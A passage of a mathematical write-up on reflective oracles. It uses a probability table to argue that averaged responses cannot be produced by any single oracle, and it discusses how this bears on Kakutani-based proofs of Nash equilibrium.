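| Oracle with x = 1/2 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Oracle with x = 1 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of these two | 62.5% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Oracle with x = √0.625 ≈ 0.791 | 62.5% | 16.6% | 20.9% |

Only x = √0.625 gives move 1 its probability in the average response, but it gives the other two moves the wrong probabilities, so no oracle produces that response. If we made B's set of responses convex by adding all such averages, Kakutani's theorem might give an equilibrium that the players can't reach with any oracle.

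One could instead obtain the missing averages from machines that don't halt, since an oracle may complete those in any way. But this would treat a player who chooses a move as one who never does.

The existence proof for ordinary oracles avoids this obstacle because it needs only the set of allowed answers to each query to be convex. The probabilities of longer computations then follow from the one-step rules, so the set of possible responses of a whole machine need not be convex. Choosing between equilibria in terms of strategies does require that set to be convex.

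We could produce the average by tossing a fair coin once to choose between x = 1/2 and x = 1, then using the chosen value for both of B's calls (worked here). But the two calls would then be correlated, and the proof that agents with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium relies on independent calls.
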